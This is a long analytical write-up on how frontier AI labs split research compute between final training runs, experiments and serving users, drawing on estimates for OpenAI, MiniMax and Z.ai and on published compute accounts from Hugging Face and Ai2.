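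Epoch's estimates of OpenAI's fleet provide a check on the assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. They imply that GPT-4.5 used about 11% of the company's chip-time in 2024. If research had the same share of chip-time as of spending, 74%, GPT-4.5 used about 15% of research chip-time, compared with 8.6% of research spending in the calculation above. The two shares differ because OpenAI's $6.8 billion bill, spread over an average fleet of about 214,000 H100-equivalents, comes to about $3.60 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Older chips probably explain part of the higher price, since they tend to cost more for the same amount of computing. Using the larger fleet that Epoch derives from OpenAI's cloud bills would lower the 15% to about 13%. Both figures are within the range for GPT-4.5's cost, but they suggest that 9.6% for all final runs is a little low.

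### Results for the three companies

Denain and Wu find that final training runs accounted for less than half of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, as at OpenAI. MiniMax sells language models and a video generator called Hailuo. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, develops the GLM language models.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Models released in | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
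|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | April 2024 – March 2025 | 9.6% | $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141m | 2025 | 22.6% | $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m | October 2024 – September 2025 | 12.3% | $27m |

The error ranges are wide. For MiniMax without its video models, Denain and Wu give a median of 12.2% and a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, which is nearly a factor of two in each direction. Their assumptions about price and utilisation alone are enough to produce that spread. Applying the same factor gives roughly 6% to 24% for Z.ai and 11% to 45% for MiniMax as a whole, though the true range for MiniMax must be wider because the cost of the video model is also uncertain. A similar calculation for OpenAI, using the ranges for GPT-4.5, gives about 5% to 20%.

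These ranges overlap too much to rank the three companies. The comparison between MiniMax and Z.ai is somewhat more reliable than their ranges suggest, because an error in the assumed market price of an H800 would shift both shares in the same direction. OpenAI's share is estimated from separate evidence about a different type of chip, so its errors won't necessarily be in the same direction as theirs.

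### How the assumptions move the shares

The OpenAI figure depends on the period over which the company amortised its research compute, which Epoch assumed to be two years. With final runs at $480 million, the alternatives are:

| Amortisation period | Research compute in 2024 | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $4bn | 12% |
| Two years (Epoch AI's assumption) | $5bn | 9.6% |
| Four years | $7bn | 7% |

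Final runs would make up just 16% of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training, even with amortised research compute excluded. Most of that $3 billion must therefore have gone to something other than the final runs of released models.

MiniMax's share depends mainly on one product, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. They also describe Hailuo 02 as about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute that year, though $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. The two statements may be compatible, because the medians of skewed estimates don't necessarily add up to the median of the total, and a share of compute can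 differ from a share of cost. MiniMax's 22.6% is still uncertain, since around half of it comes from a model whose estimated cost spans a factor of ten.

The Chinese companies' research spending figures also have problems, even though they come from official filings. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for those nine months plus the preceding quarter. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent nothing on research compute in the extra quarter. If it spent $30 million, for example, MiniMax's share would fall from 22.6% to about 19%.

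The separate breakdown for Z.ai shows spending of $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the second half of 2024. Because spending rose so quickly, the estimated share depends heavily on the assumed delay between spending and release. With no delay, the estimate would use spending from October 2024 to September 2025. Even if spending stopped growing after June 2025, Z.ai would have spent about $290 million in that period, and the final runs' share would be 9% instead of 12%. Z.ai's figure also covers only the fees it paid to outside compute providers. The company owns some equipment, which the prospectus does not report separately, so its true research compute was somewhat larger and the final runs' share somewhat smaller.

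Denain and Wu give a utilisation range for reinforcement learning of 5–20% in the body of the article, but 1–10% in the appendix on the simulation. The middle of the range is about 10% in the body and 3% in the appendix, so a reinforcement learning operation costs about three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a run's FLOP, the choice of range changes the cost of the whole run by about 5%. If it accounts for 10%, the run costs over 40% more with the appendix's range. Analysts who apply the method to newer models, which use more reinforcement learning, will have to choose between the two ranges.

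MiniMax-M2 is the only model in the sample that its developer trained in 8 bits. Denain and Wu assign the H800 an 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second, although they describe its peak speeds as equal to those of the H100, which has an 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. Using the higher figure with the same utilisation would lower the estimated cost of training M2 by about a quarter.

### Spending, FLOP and the remainder

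All these percentages are shares of spending. Converting them to shares of FLOP requires knowing how efficiently each kind of work uses the chips. Suppose that final runs take 10% of research spending and reach 35% utilisation, while other research averages 15% once idle time and failed jobs are included. A final run then performs more than twice as many operations per dollar as other research, and its share of the FLOP is about 21%. A final run that consisted largely of reinforcement learning might reach only 10% utilisation, which would reduce its share of the FLOP to about 7%, below its share of spending.

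The right conversion depends on the purpose. The share of chip-time is the better measure for estimating how many chips a lab could move from experiments to its flagship model. It is close to the share of spending if the lab pays similar prices for all its chips. Comparing a model's training compute with a lab's total number of operations requires the share of FLOP.

Epoch calculates the other 77% to 90% of research spending by subtraction and has no direct measurement of any part of it. This remainder includes spending on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, as well as on any chips that the company rented but did not use. Any error in the estimate also changes the remainder. If OpenAI's final runs really cost $750 million, the remainder wrongly includes $270 million of that cost.

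Some of the work in the remainder is closer to a final run than to an experiment. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, count compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute. If a fifth of OpenAI's remainder had gone on such data for its released models, their share under the guidelines would be 28% instead of 10%. Nobody outside the company knows the real fraction. The remainder also includes very large models that a lab trains but decides not to release, even if it trained them exactly as it would train a flagship, and models it keeps in-house so that smaller ones can learn from them.

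Denain and Wu also leave out models that companies trained for particular customers and never released to the public. They think this makes little difference, because such models were probably either smaller than the companies' public ones or built from the same base with a little extra training.

The central estimates suggest that the final runs of released models took well under half of research compute spending at three companies of very different sizes. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that labs spend 90% of their research compute on experiments.

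### Whether followers need fewer experiments

OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on research compute as either Chinese company. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders should be able to skip much of the leaders' experimentation. Ideas spread through papers and rumours. A follower can also train on a stronger model's output, study its behaviour for clues about how its developer built it, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. If followers need less compute for experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute.

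MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Claude was a likely source of help, since Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, more than it attributed to either of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Z.ai does not fit, since its 12.3% is hardly distinguishable from OpenAI's 9.6%. The evidence that Z.ai also learned from Claude is very weak. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but a model can pick up that habit from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give the finding little weight.

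MiniMax's fit is also less clear than it first appears. Without Hailuo, its share drops to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low because the calculation removes the cost of Hailuo's final runs but leaves all the research behind Hailuo in the total. If Hailuo's share of MiniMax's research compute matched its share of revenue, the final-run share for the company's other models would be about 18%. The prediction therefore rests on the difference between 18% and 10%, and both numbers could be off by about a factor of two. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because there are only three data points.

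Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes instead from the same numbers that copying the leaders has not removed the need to experiment, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The article counts everything outside the final runs as experiments, which overstates their share, but its conclusion is plausible for other reasons. A follower still has to find out which of the leader's rumoured methods work, then do its own training run, which may take three months. Training on a stronger model's answers also does not entirely replace reinforcement learning, so the follower probably has to build its own reinforcement learning tasks and software.

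A more basic problem is that the final runs' share is a poor measure of how much a follower saves. If a leader spends $90 million on other research and $10 million on a final run, a follower that needs half as much of both spends $45 million and $5 million, so its share is still 10%. This is realistic because learning from a stronger model can also reduce the compute needed for the final run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites estimates of 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and, much more speculatively, 4×10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. It also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, with a method that included learning from other models' output. The article's own guess is that such learning can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, though not tenfold.

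The share also depends on what a company releases. A company that releases nearly everything it trains will have a higher share than one that keeps large models to itself, even if both run the same number of experiments. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent on experiments to reach the same level of capability, but outsiders do not have those figures.

### Whether the share fell after 2024

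Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 9.6% cannot by itself show that the final run's share fell, because that takes estimates for at least two years. There is no estimate for 2023, and there seems to be no outside estimate for 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a list of its work on the subject that runs to November 2026, has newer figures for total compute spending, revenue and chip costs but none for the final runs' share. When Epoch AI published its estimates of the labs' fleets in September 2026, it still referred back to its 2024 figure for that share.

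Indirect evidence suggests that the final run took a smaller share of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI put the company's projected spending on research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion, and thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If it also cost less than GPT-4.5's $430 million, it took under 5% of the year's research compute, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4.5 in 2024.

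But the result depends on which model represents 2024. GPT-4o was also a major release that year, and its final run used only about 1% of research compute. If GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's compute, or 6×10^25 FLOP, its final run would have cost about $135 million on the same assumptions, or 1.5% of the $9 billion spent on research compute. The flagship's share could therefore have risen slightly since GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large run for its time, so a fall from its share is partly a return to normal.

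The combined share for all final runs is even harder to infer. To keep it at 9.6%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $860 million on final runs in 2025. Since GPT-5's final run cost less than $430 million, those for its other releases would have had to cost more than $430 million. That would mean many more large final runs than in 2024, when all final runs except GPT-4.5's cost about $90 million in total. So the combined share probably fell as well, though a few expensive models that outsiders know little about could have kept it from falling.

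Evidence from Anthropic could point the other way. The company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to a press report, and Epoch AI treats that figure as its research compute spending for the year. If Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP in 8 bits, as *My picture of the present in AI* estimates, the run would cost about $1.1 billion on H100s at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. That is 27% of the 2025 figure, or about 13% of the roughly $8.8 billion that Anthropic seems to have spent on research and internal use in the twelve months to June 2026. One model would then have taken a larger share of research compute than all of OpenAI's final runs did in 2024. However, the FLOP estimate comes from outside the company, and Anthropic uses several kinds of chips whose prices may differ a good deal from the H100's. There is also no earlier figure for Anthropic, so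 we can't tell whether its own share rose or fell.

Better data would have to come from the labs. Anthropic's prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how the company decides the split. But in September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things labs should measure for the public, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. To explain the lag, such a measure has to separate final runs from other research, and labs have to report it for several years under the same definition.

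## What the experiments are and how much compute they need

Experiments probably use much of the research compute that doesn't go into final training runs, but the largest labs publish almost nothing about them. The best evidence comes from the company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Both release their models openly and have published what they ran and how much compute it took.

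### From a small ablation to a trial run

A lab needs experiments because nobody can reliably predict which changes to a training recipe will help. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its small model SmolLM3, notes that adding scientific papers to the training data can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text. This happens because the papers are highly specialised and share a narrow academic style.

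The experiment that needs the least compute is an ablation on a small model. The team trains a baseline, changes one thing, trains again with everything else the same, and compares the two models on a set of tests. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for the next ablation. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face mostly used a model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on 45 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each run takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, which is roughly 300 chip-hours, or $600 at $2 an hour. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so an ablation used about a thousandth of the main run's chip-hours.

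Some questions can only be answered with a model of the final size. For these, Hugging Face trained the full 3-billion-parameter model but stopped after 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final amount. Scaling down from the main run, each of these shorter runs took about 2,500 chip-hours. To choose between two collections of English web pages, the team tried five mixtures, from 20/80 to 80/20, for about $25,000 in total. The even split and the 60/40 split did best. The team also settled on making 10% of the training text computer code, rather than the 25% recommended in published advice, because the model did noticeably worse on English tests at 25%.

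If the final model is too large even for short runs, labs have to experiment on a smaller model of similar design. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot ran some of its ablations on a model that uses half a billion parameters per token.

A team can also start an experiment from a run that is already under way. Hugging Face took a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, at about 7 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion tokens on different data. This lets a team test how new data affects a well-trained model without training one from scratch each time.

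An ablation compares two recipes at one size, whereas a scaling series shows how a recipe improves as compute grows. The team trains the same recipe at several sizes and fits a curve to the results. The usual measure is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a common form of the curve is:

**loss = E + a × C^(−b)**

C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b determine how quickly the rest falls. Suppose runs of 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP give losses of 2.60, 2.31, 2.10 and 1.95. These invented results fit a curve in which E is 1.60 and the rest of the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The curve predicts a loss of about 1.73 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times larger than the largest of the four. The four runs take 1.11×10^23 FLOP in total, and the largest uses nine-tenths of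 it.

The best settings also change with size. One of them is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable if it is too high. Larger models usually need lower rates. Hugging Face lists a peak rate of 4.2×10^−4 for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and 3.2×10^−4 for one with 67 billion. Trying five rates at full size would use as much compute as five final runs. Instead, a team can find the best rate at several small sizes and extrapolate, or rescale parts of the network so that one rate works well at every size.

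The last step is a trial run near full scale, with the final code and data and a large share of the chips. It tests the extrapolation on a model much closer in size to the flagship, and can expose faults that smaller runs never trigger.

### How experiments mislead

The most expensive mistake is adopting a method whose advantage disappears in larger runs. The table compares the recipe from the example above with a hypothetical new method.

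| Training compute | Loss with the old recipe | Loss with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.31 | 2.27 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.73 | 1.75 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the old recipe would need twice the compute to match the new method, so the new method appears to double efficiency. But the new method's loss falls more slowly than the old recipe's as compute grows. At 10^26 FLOP, the old recipe could match it with a quarter of the compute, so a lab that relied on the small test would waste three-quarters of the compute in its flagship's training run. A lab could catch this with a scaling series, in which the new method's lead in loss would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04 and then to nothing.

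A lab can also reject a method that would have helped at full scale. Hugging Face advises that a team can confidently rule out a change that hurts performance at small scale, while a change that helps needs a longer test. Ruling out changes this way saves compute, but it would exclude any method that works only in large runs. Epoch AI notes that some innovations save more compute as runs get larger, such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

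*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better pre-training methods raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If the estimate is right, small experiments greatly understate how much new methods improve efficiency at frontier scale.

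Chance can produce an apparent gain too. To save time, Hugging Face scored its small ablations on 1,000 questions from each test. If a model answers half of them correctly, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Comparing models by their loss can also mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but the model isn't necessarily more capable.

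Some faults appear only in the full run. SmolLM3's training slowed sharply within hours of starting. The storage system could not keep all 24 terabytes of training data ready, and the program that fed data to the chips built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. The ablations had been too short to expose either problem.

After the team had fixed both, training ran smoothly for two days. Then tests at about 1 trillion tokens showed that the model was doing worse than its smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. The team had split SmolLM3 across two chips because it was too large for one chip's memory, and a bug used the same random numbers to set the starting parameters in both parts. The 3-billion-parameter ablations had the same bug, but their results still looked sensible because each ablation compared two runs that both had it.

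The team confirmed the cause by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split. It then discarded the first trillion tokens of training and started again. The loss was still falling, so the team might not have noticed the bug without the older model's checkpoints for comparison.

### A budget for a large run

The cost of the experiments depends mostly on the largest ones. The table shows an invented budget for a lab that plans a final run of 10^26 FLOP, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. It assumes H100s at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

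| Work | Runs | FLOP per run | Total FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ablations | 500 | 3×10^20 | 1.5×10^23 | $0.24m |
| Ten scaling series | 40 | 10^20 to 10^23 | 1.1×10^24 | $1.8m |
| Medium-sized tests | 30 | 10^23 | 3×10^24 | $4.8m |
| Trial runs at a tenth of full scale | 3 | 10^25 | 3×10^25 | $48m |
| All experiments | 573 | | 3.4×10^25 | $55m |
| Final run | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $160m |

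The three trial runs account for 88% of the experiments' cost, and the 500 small ablations for less than half a percent. Doubling the number of ablations would add $240,000, while a fourth trial would add $16 million. The total is probably too low, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. At 15% utilisation, the experiments would cost $128 million.

Even that is less than the cost of the final run. At OpenAI in 2024, research compute outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Small ablations can't account for that spending, since nine times the cost of this final run would pay for three million of them. So most of a frontier lab's other research compute must go to larger experiments or to work other than experiments.

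### What published accounts show

Hugging Face reports 276,480 chip-hours for SmolLM3's main pre-training run, 115,200 for more than 100 ablations, and 46,080 for the restart and debugging. Experiments and faults therefore took 0.58 chip-hours for every chip-hour of the main run. This ratio may be slightly low, because the published table gives 15 days for the pre-training ablations but the accompanying text gives 20, which would raise the ratio to 0.67. Neither ratio includes post-training.

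Ai2 has published two accounts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the OLMo models up to OLMo 2, all with at most 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, about half the 913 MWh used for final training. But the final-training figure includes about 84 MWh for models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting that electricity as development raises the ratio of development to final training from 0.50 to 0.66.

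Ai2's ratio was about 0.70 when measured in chip-hours. This is higher than the energy ratio because a chip-hour of development used less electricity than a chip-hour of final training. That suggests the chips were less busy during experiments, though Ai2 trained one of the final models on different hardware.

About 70% of the development cost came from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the largest sizes that Ai2 trained. It came from 531 runs, rather than from a few near-scale trials as in the invented budget. On average, each run used about a three-hundredth of the energy of the final OLMo 2 run of the same size. A few runs may have been much longer than average, but hundreds of short runs on full-size models can evidently add up to a large cost.

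The second account, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million chip-hours, 4.6 times the 1.49 million used for the final runs. Ai2 also used 4.87 million hours on a different type of chip to generate synthetic data. Measured by emissions from electricity, which allows both types of chip to be counted together, the final runs made up 16% of the total.

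| Project | Final runs | Experiments, failed runs and debugging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, pre-training only | 276,480 chip-hours | 161,280 chip-hours | 0.58 |
| OLMo models up to OLMo 2 | 913 MWh | 459 MWh | 0.50 |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | 1.49m chip-hours | 6.85m chip-hours | 4.6 |

Ai2's ratio rose mainly because Olmo 3 went through more stages of training, each with its own choices to test. Morrison and colleagues count at least six major cycles of development, compared with one for a model that needs only pre-training. In pre-training, development took 68.5% of the chip-hours, or about two for every hour of the final run. In mid-training, which follows pre-training and uses carefully selected data, it took 97.5%, or 39 for every hour of the final run. Development's share was above 91% in every stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning. Final runs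 in these later stages are short, so a team can make many attempts. The stages after pre-training account for at least 4 million of the 6.85 million development hours.

The 2025 paper found that development used half as much energy as final training, or a third of the total. Measured the same way, Olmo 3's development used 81% of the total, so the final runs' share fell from 67% to 19%. With the same total compute, a final run would be three and a half times smaller at the lower share. The 2026 paper instead describes development's share of total compute as rising from about 50% to 82%.

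Such a change at a frontier lab could explain much of its flagship's lag. OpenAI's final runs already used only about a tenth of its research compute by 2024, so a fall that steep after 2024 would have taken them below 3%. Any such change at OpenAI more likely came before 2024.

Morrison and colleagues point out that their 82% for Olmo 3 falls within the 77–90% that Denain and Wu found for everything outside final runs at three companies. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the companies' figures include synthetic data and idle chips, which the Olmo 3 figure leaves out.

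Open projects may understate a frontier lab's ratio because they build on other people's experiments. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a proven design, and SmolLM3 used the recipe for SmolLM2 and datasets from earlier projects. Its table doesn't include the compute used to develop them. A lab trying to build the best model has to test ideas that nobody has published. It also spends compute on basic research and abandoned models, which an account of one successful release can miss.

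However, the same experiments use more compute relative to a small final run than to a large one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 213 million chip-hours, some 770 times as many as SmolLM3's main run. If OpenAI had run only the experiments that Hugging Face ran, those experiments would have used less than 0.1% as much compute as the final run. The ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute stays high at a large lab only if it runs more or larger experiments as its models grow.

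Even these partial accounts are unusual. According to Morrison and colleagues' 2025 paper, most developers that report anything cover only their final runs. One of the fuller early accounts was for BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with about 175 billion parameters. That account included the electricity that idle machines used and the emissions from making the hardware.

### Another experiment or a larger run

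A lab about to start its final run can use its remaining compute to make the run larger or to do another experiment. A larger run improves the model by a fairly predictable amount. An experiment may produce no improvement, but a successful one makes this run and later ones more efficient.

Suppose a lab moves 10% of the compute for its final run to one more trial. The final run is then 90% as large, so the trial has to raise efficiency by 11% to make up for the lost compute in that run. If only one trial in four succeeds, a success has to raise efficiency by about 44% for the lab to break even on average. If the improvement also helps the next two flagship models, and all three runs are the same size, the required gain drops to about 14%. It is lower still if each run is larger than the last.

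Small improvements can therefore justify many cheap experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. The same cut would save $1.6 million on the $160 million run in the budget above, enough for more than 2,500 small ablations at $600 each.

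Several things limit the value of further experiments. A lab that waits for results may release its model later than its rivals do. Improvements leak to competitors, who benefit without running the experiments themselves. Researchers who work in parallel tend to duplicate one another's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles progress. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this effect.

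Epoch AI suggests that leading labs may prefer proven recipes because a failed gamble costs much more when their runs are many times larger. This caution discourages untested changes to the final run but makes testing them beforehand more valuable.

### Whether progress depends on experiment compute

If better training methods depend mainly on researchers' ideas, a lab could move compute from experiments to its flagship model without losing much progress, but if they depend on large experiments, doing so would make later models worse. Economists have studied how much progress depends on experiments because it also affects how fast AI could improve if AI systems did researchers' work but the supply of chips stayed fixed.

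Whitfill and Wu describe a disagreement over whether researchers' labour can substitute for compute. Researchers may be able to make up for limited compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing them better and testing more ideas on small models. Sceptics reply that compute and labour are complements, because every idea eventually needs a test that takes a lot of compute, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

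To find out which is closer to the truth, Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. A value above 1 means that compute and labour are substitutes, below 1 means that they are complements, and zero means that neither can replace the other. They test whether labs used more compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024.

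The answer depends on how they measure compute. With total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. Their alternative model instead uses the number of experiments that a lab can run near the scale of its current models:

**near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute**

Here x reflects how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. On this measure, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. Relative to a researcher's salary, the price of a unit of compute fell, while the cost of an experiment near the scale of the newest model rose.

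The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, a ratio they took from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. But their training figures come from estimates for individual models, and on that basis OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times its training compute.

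A constant error would not change the estimated elasticity, but a changing ratio could. At Ai2, the ratio of development to final training, measured in chip-hours, rose more than sixfold from the earlier OLMo models to Olmo 3. Assuming a fixed ratio is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

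Over a longer period, labour appears to matter more than compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2. Under this formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, compared with 15% for doubling compute. Compute still drove much of the progress because it grew enormously over that period. But the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so it can't show whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements.

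Compute's weight is probably higher than 0.2 at today's labs. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending shows how much output responds to a little more of that input. Research compute came to about 46% of OpenAI's R&D costs in 2025 and at least 61% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Not all of this compute goes to experiments, but the figures suggest that labs expect much more from additional compute than a weight of 0.2 implies.

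The origins of past innovations are also weak evidence of how much compute experiments need. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models partly because they had the large amounts of compute needed to test whether a method scales. But those companies could also afford the best researchers, and DeepSeek made notable improvements to training methods with much less compute.

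Past data may not show whether staff or compute produced the progress, because both grew at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a newer theoretical paper, acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could slow progress but leaves this out of its model, so it doesn't resolve the matter either.

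AI agents that do research have begun to compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but OpenAI did not say how large it had become. Agents may help researchers choose better experiments, but they can also propose and write far more of them, which would make the chips to run them scarcer.

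Needing near-frontier experiments would not by itself make a lab's final training runs grow more slowly than its total compute. If the final run becomes ten times larger, the same number of near-frontier experiments also takes ten times the compute, so the final run keeps its share. That share falls only if the lab does more experimentation for each unit of compute in the final run, as Ai2 did when it added stages to its training.

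## How much compute to keep for serving users

An experiment or a training run occupies its chips for a limited time, but a lab has to serve a model for as long as customers use it. The compute this takes depends largely on the model's size, which the lab chooses before training begins.

### Why a larger model costs more to serve

To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses. Training takes about six, because the training program also has to work backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, give the two rules:

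**training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

**inference FLOP = 2 × parameters × tokens processed**

Both rules include only the parameters used for each token. By that measure, Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but needs as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion. The rules leave out the extra work of handling long texts.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters and its customers consume a trillion tokens a day. Serving them takes 2×10^23 FLOP a day, or about 12,000 H100s at 20% utilisation. If the model used 500 billion parameters, serving the same customers would take about 58,000 H100s. The larger model would leave researchers with over 45,000 fewer chips for as long as that demand lasted.

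Under these rules, inference has used more compute than training once customers have used more than three times as many tokens as the lab used for training, whatever the model's size. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies this to a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens, a typical amount at the time, takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion, so a year of inference took about as much compute as a training run. The balance can easily be different. In a scenario from Villalobos and Atkinson, 300 million people each use 1,000 tokens a day on a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and a year of inference takes about ten times as much compute as training.

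Larger training runs usually produce larger models. To get the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute, a lab should increase parameters and data together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With a hundred times the compute, it would train a model ten times as large on ten times the data, and serving each token would take ten times as much compute. OpenAI's fleet grew seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If its flagship's training run had grown by the same factor and followed this rule, each token would have taken about four times as much compute to serve, and the same share of the fleet could have served only about four times as many tokens.

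### Ways to trade training for inference

A lab can reduce the compute it needs to serve users by training a smaller model on more data. This is often called overtraining, because the lab uses more data than would give the lowest loss for its training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that it can cut inference compute about fivefold in exchange for 16 times as much training compute. Using that much training compute on a model one-fifth the size takes 80 times as many training tokens. Going that far saves compute overall only if serving the original model would have taken more than about 19 times as much compute as training it. Smaller reductions in model size need less extra training compute and start saving compute overall at a lower volume of use.

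Distillation also produces a smaller model, but the lab first trains a large one and then trains the small one on its output. Generating a trillion tokens of training data with a 500-billion-parameter model takes 10^24 FLOP. The lab uses this compute, and the compute to train both models, only once, and then saves compute on every token it serves. Distillation is most attractive when the lab needs the large model anyway, for research or for a few demanding customers.

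Other methods, including the long reasoning of OpenAI's o-series, use more inference to get better results from a model with less training. With repeated sampling, a model produces many answers and a program or another model picks the best. This works especially well for code and formal proofs, because a computer can check each attempt with little compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate how far some of these exchanges can go while performance stays the same:

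| Method | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model, more data | 16 times as much | a fifth |
| Pruning (removing parameters and retraining), in image models | 5 times as much | a tenth |
| Searching more moves ahead, in a board game | a tenth | 40 times as much |
| Repeated sampling of programs, few answers allowed | a tenth | 28 times as much |
| Repeated sampling of programs, unlimited attempts | a thousandth | a million times as much |

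They have little confidence in the last row, which extrapolates far beyond the data. On mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. They had too little data to estimate the exchange for chains of reasoning, and their report predates OpenAI's reasoning models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He relies on their work, so his estimate is not independent evidence.

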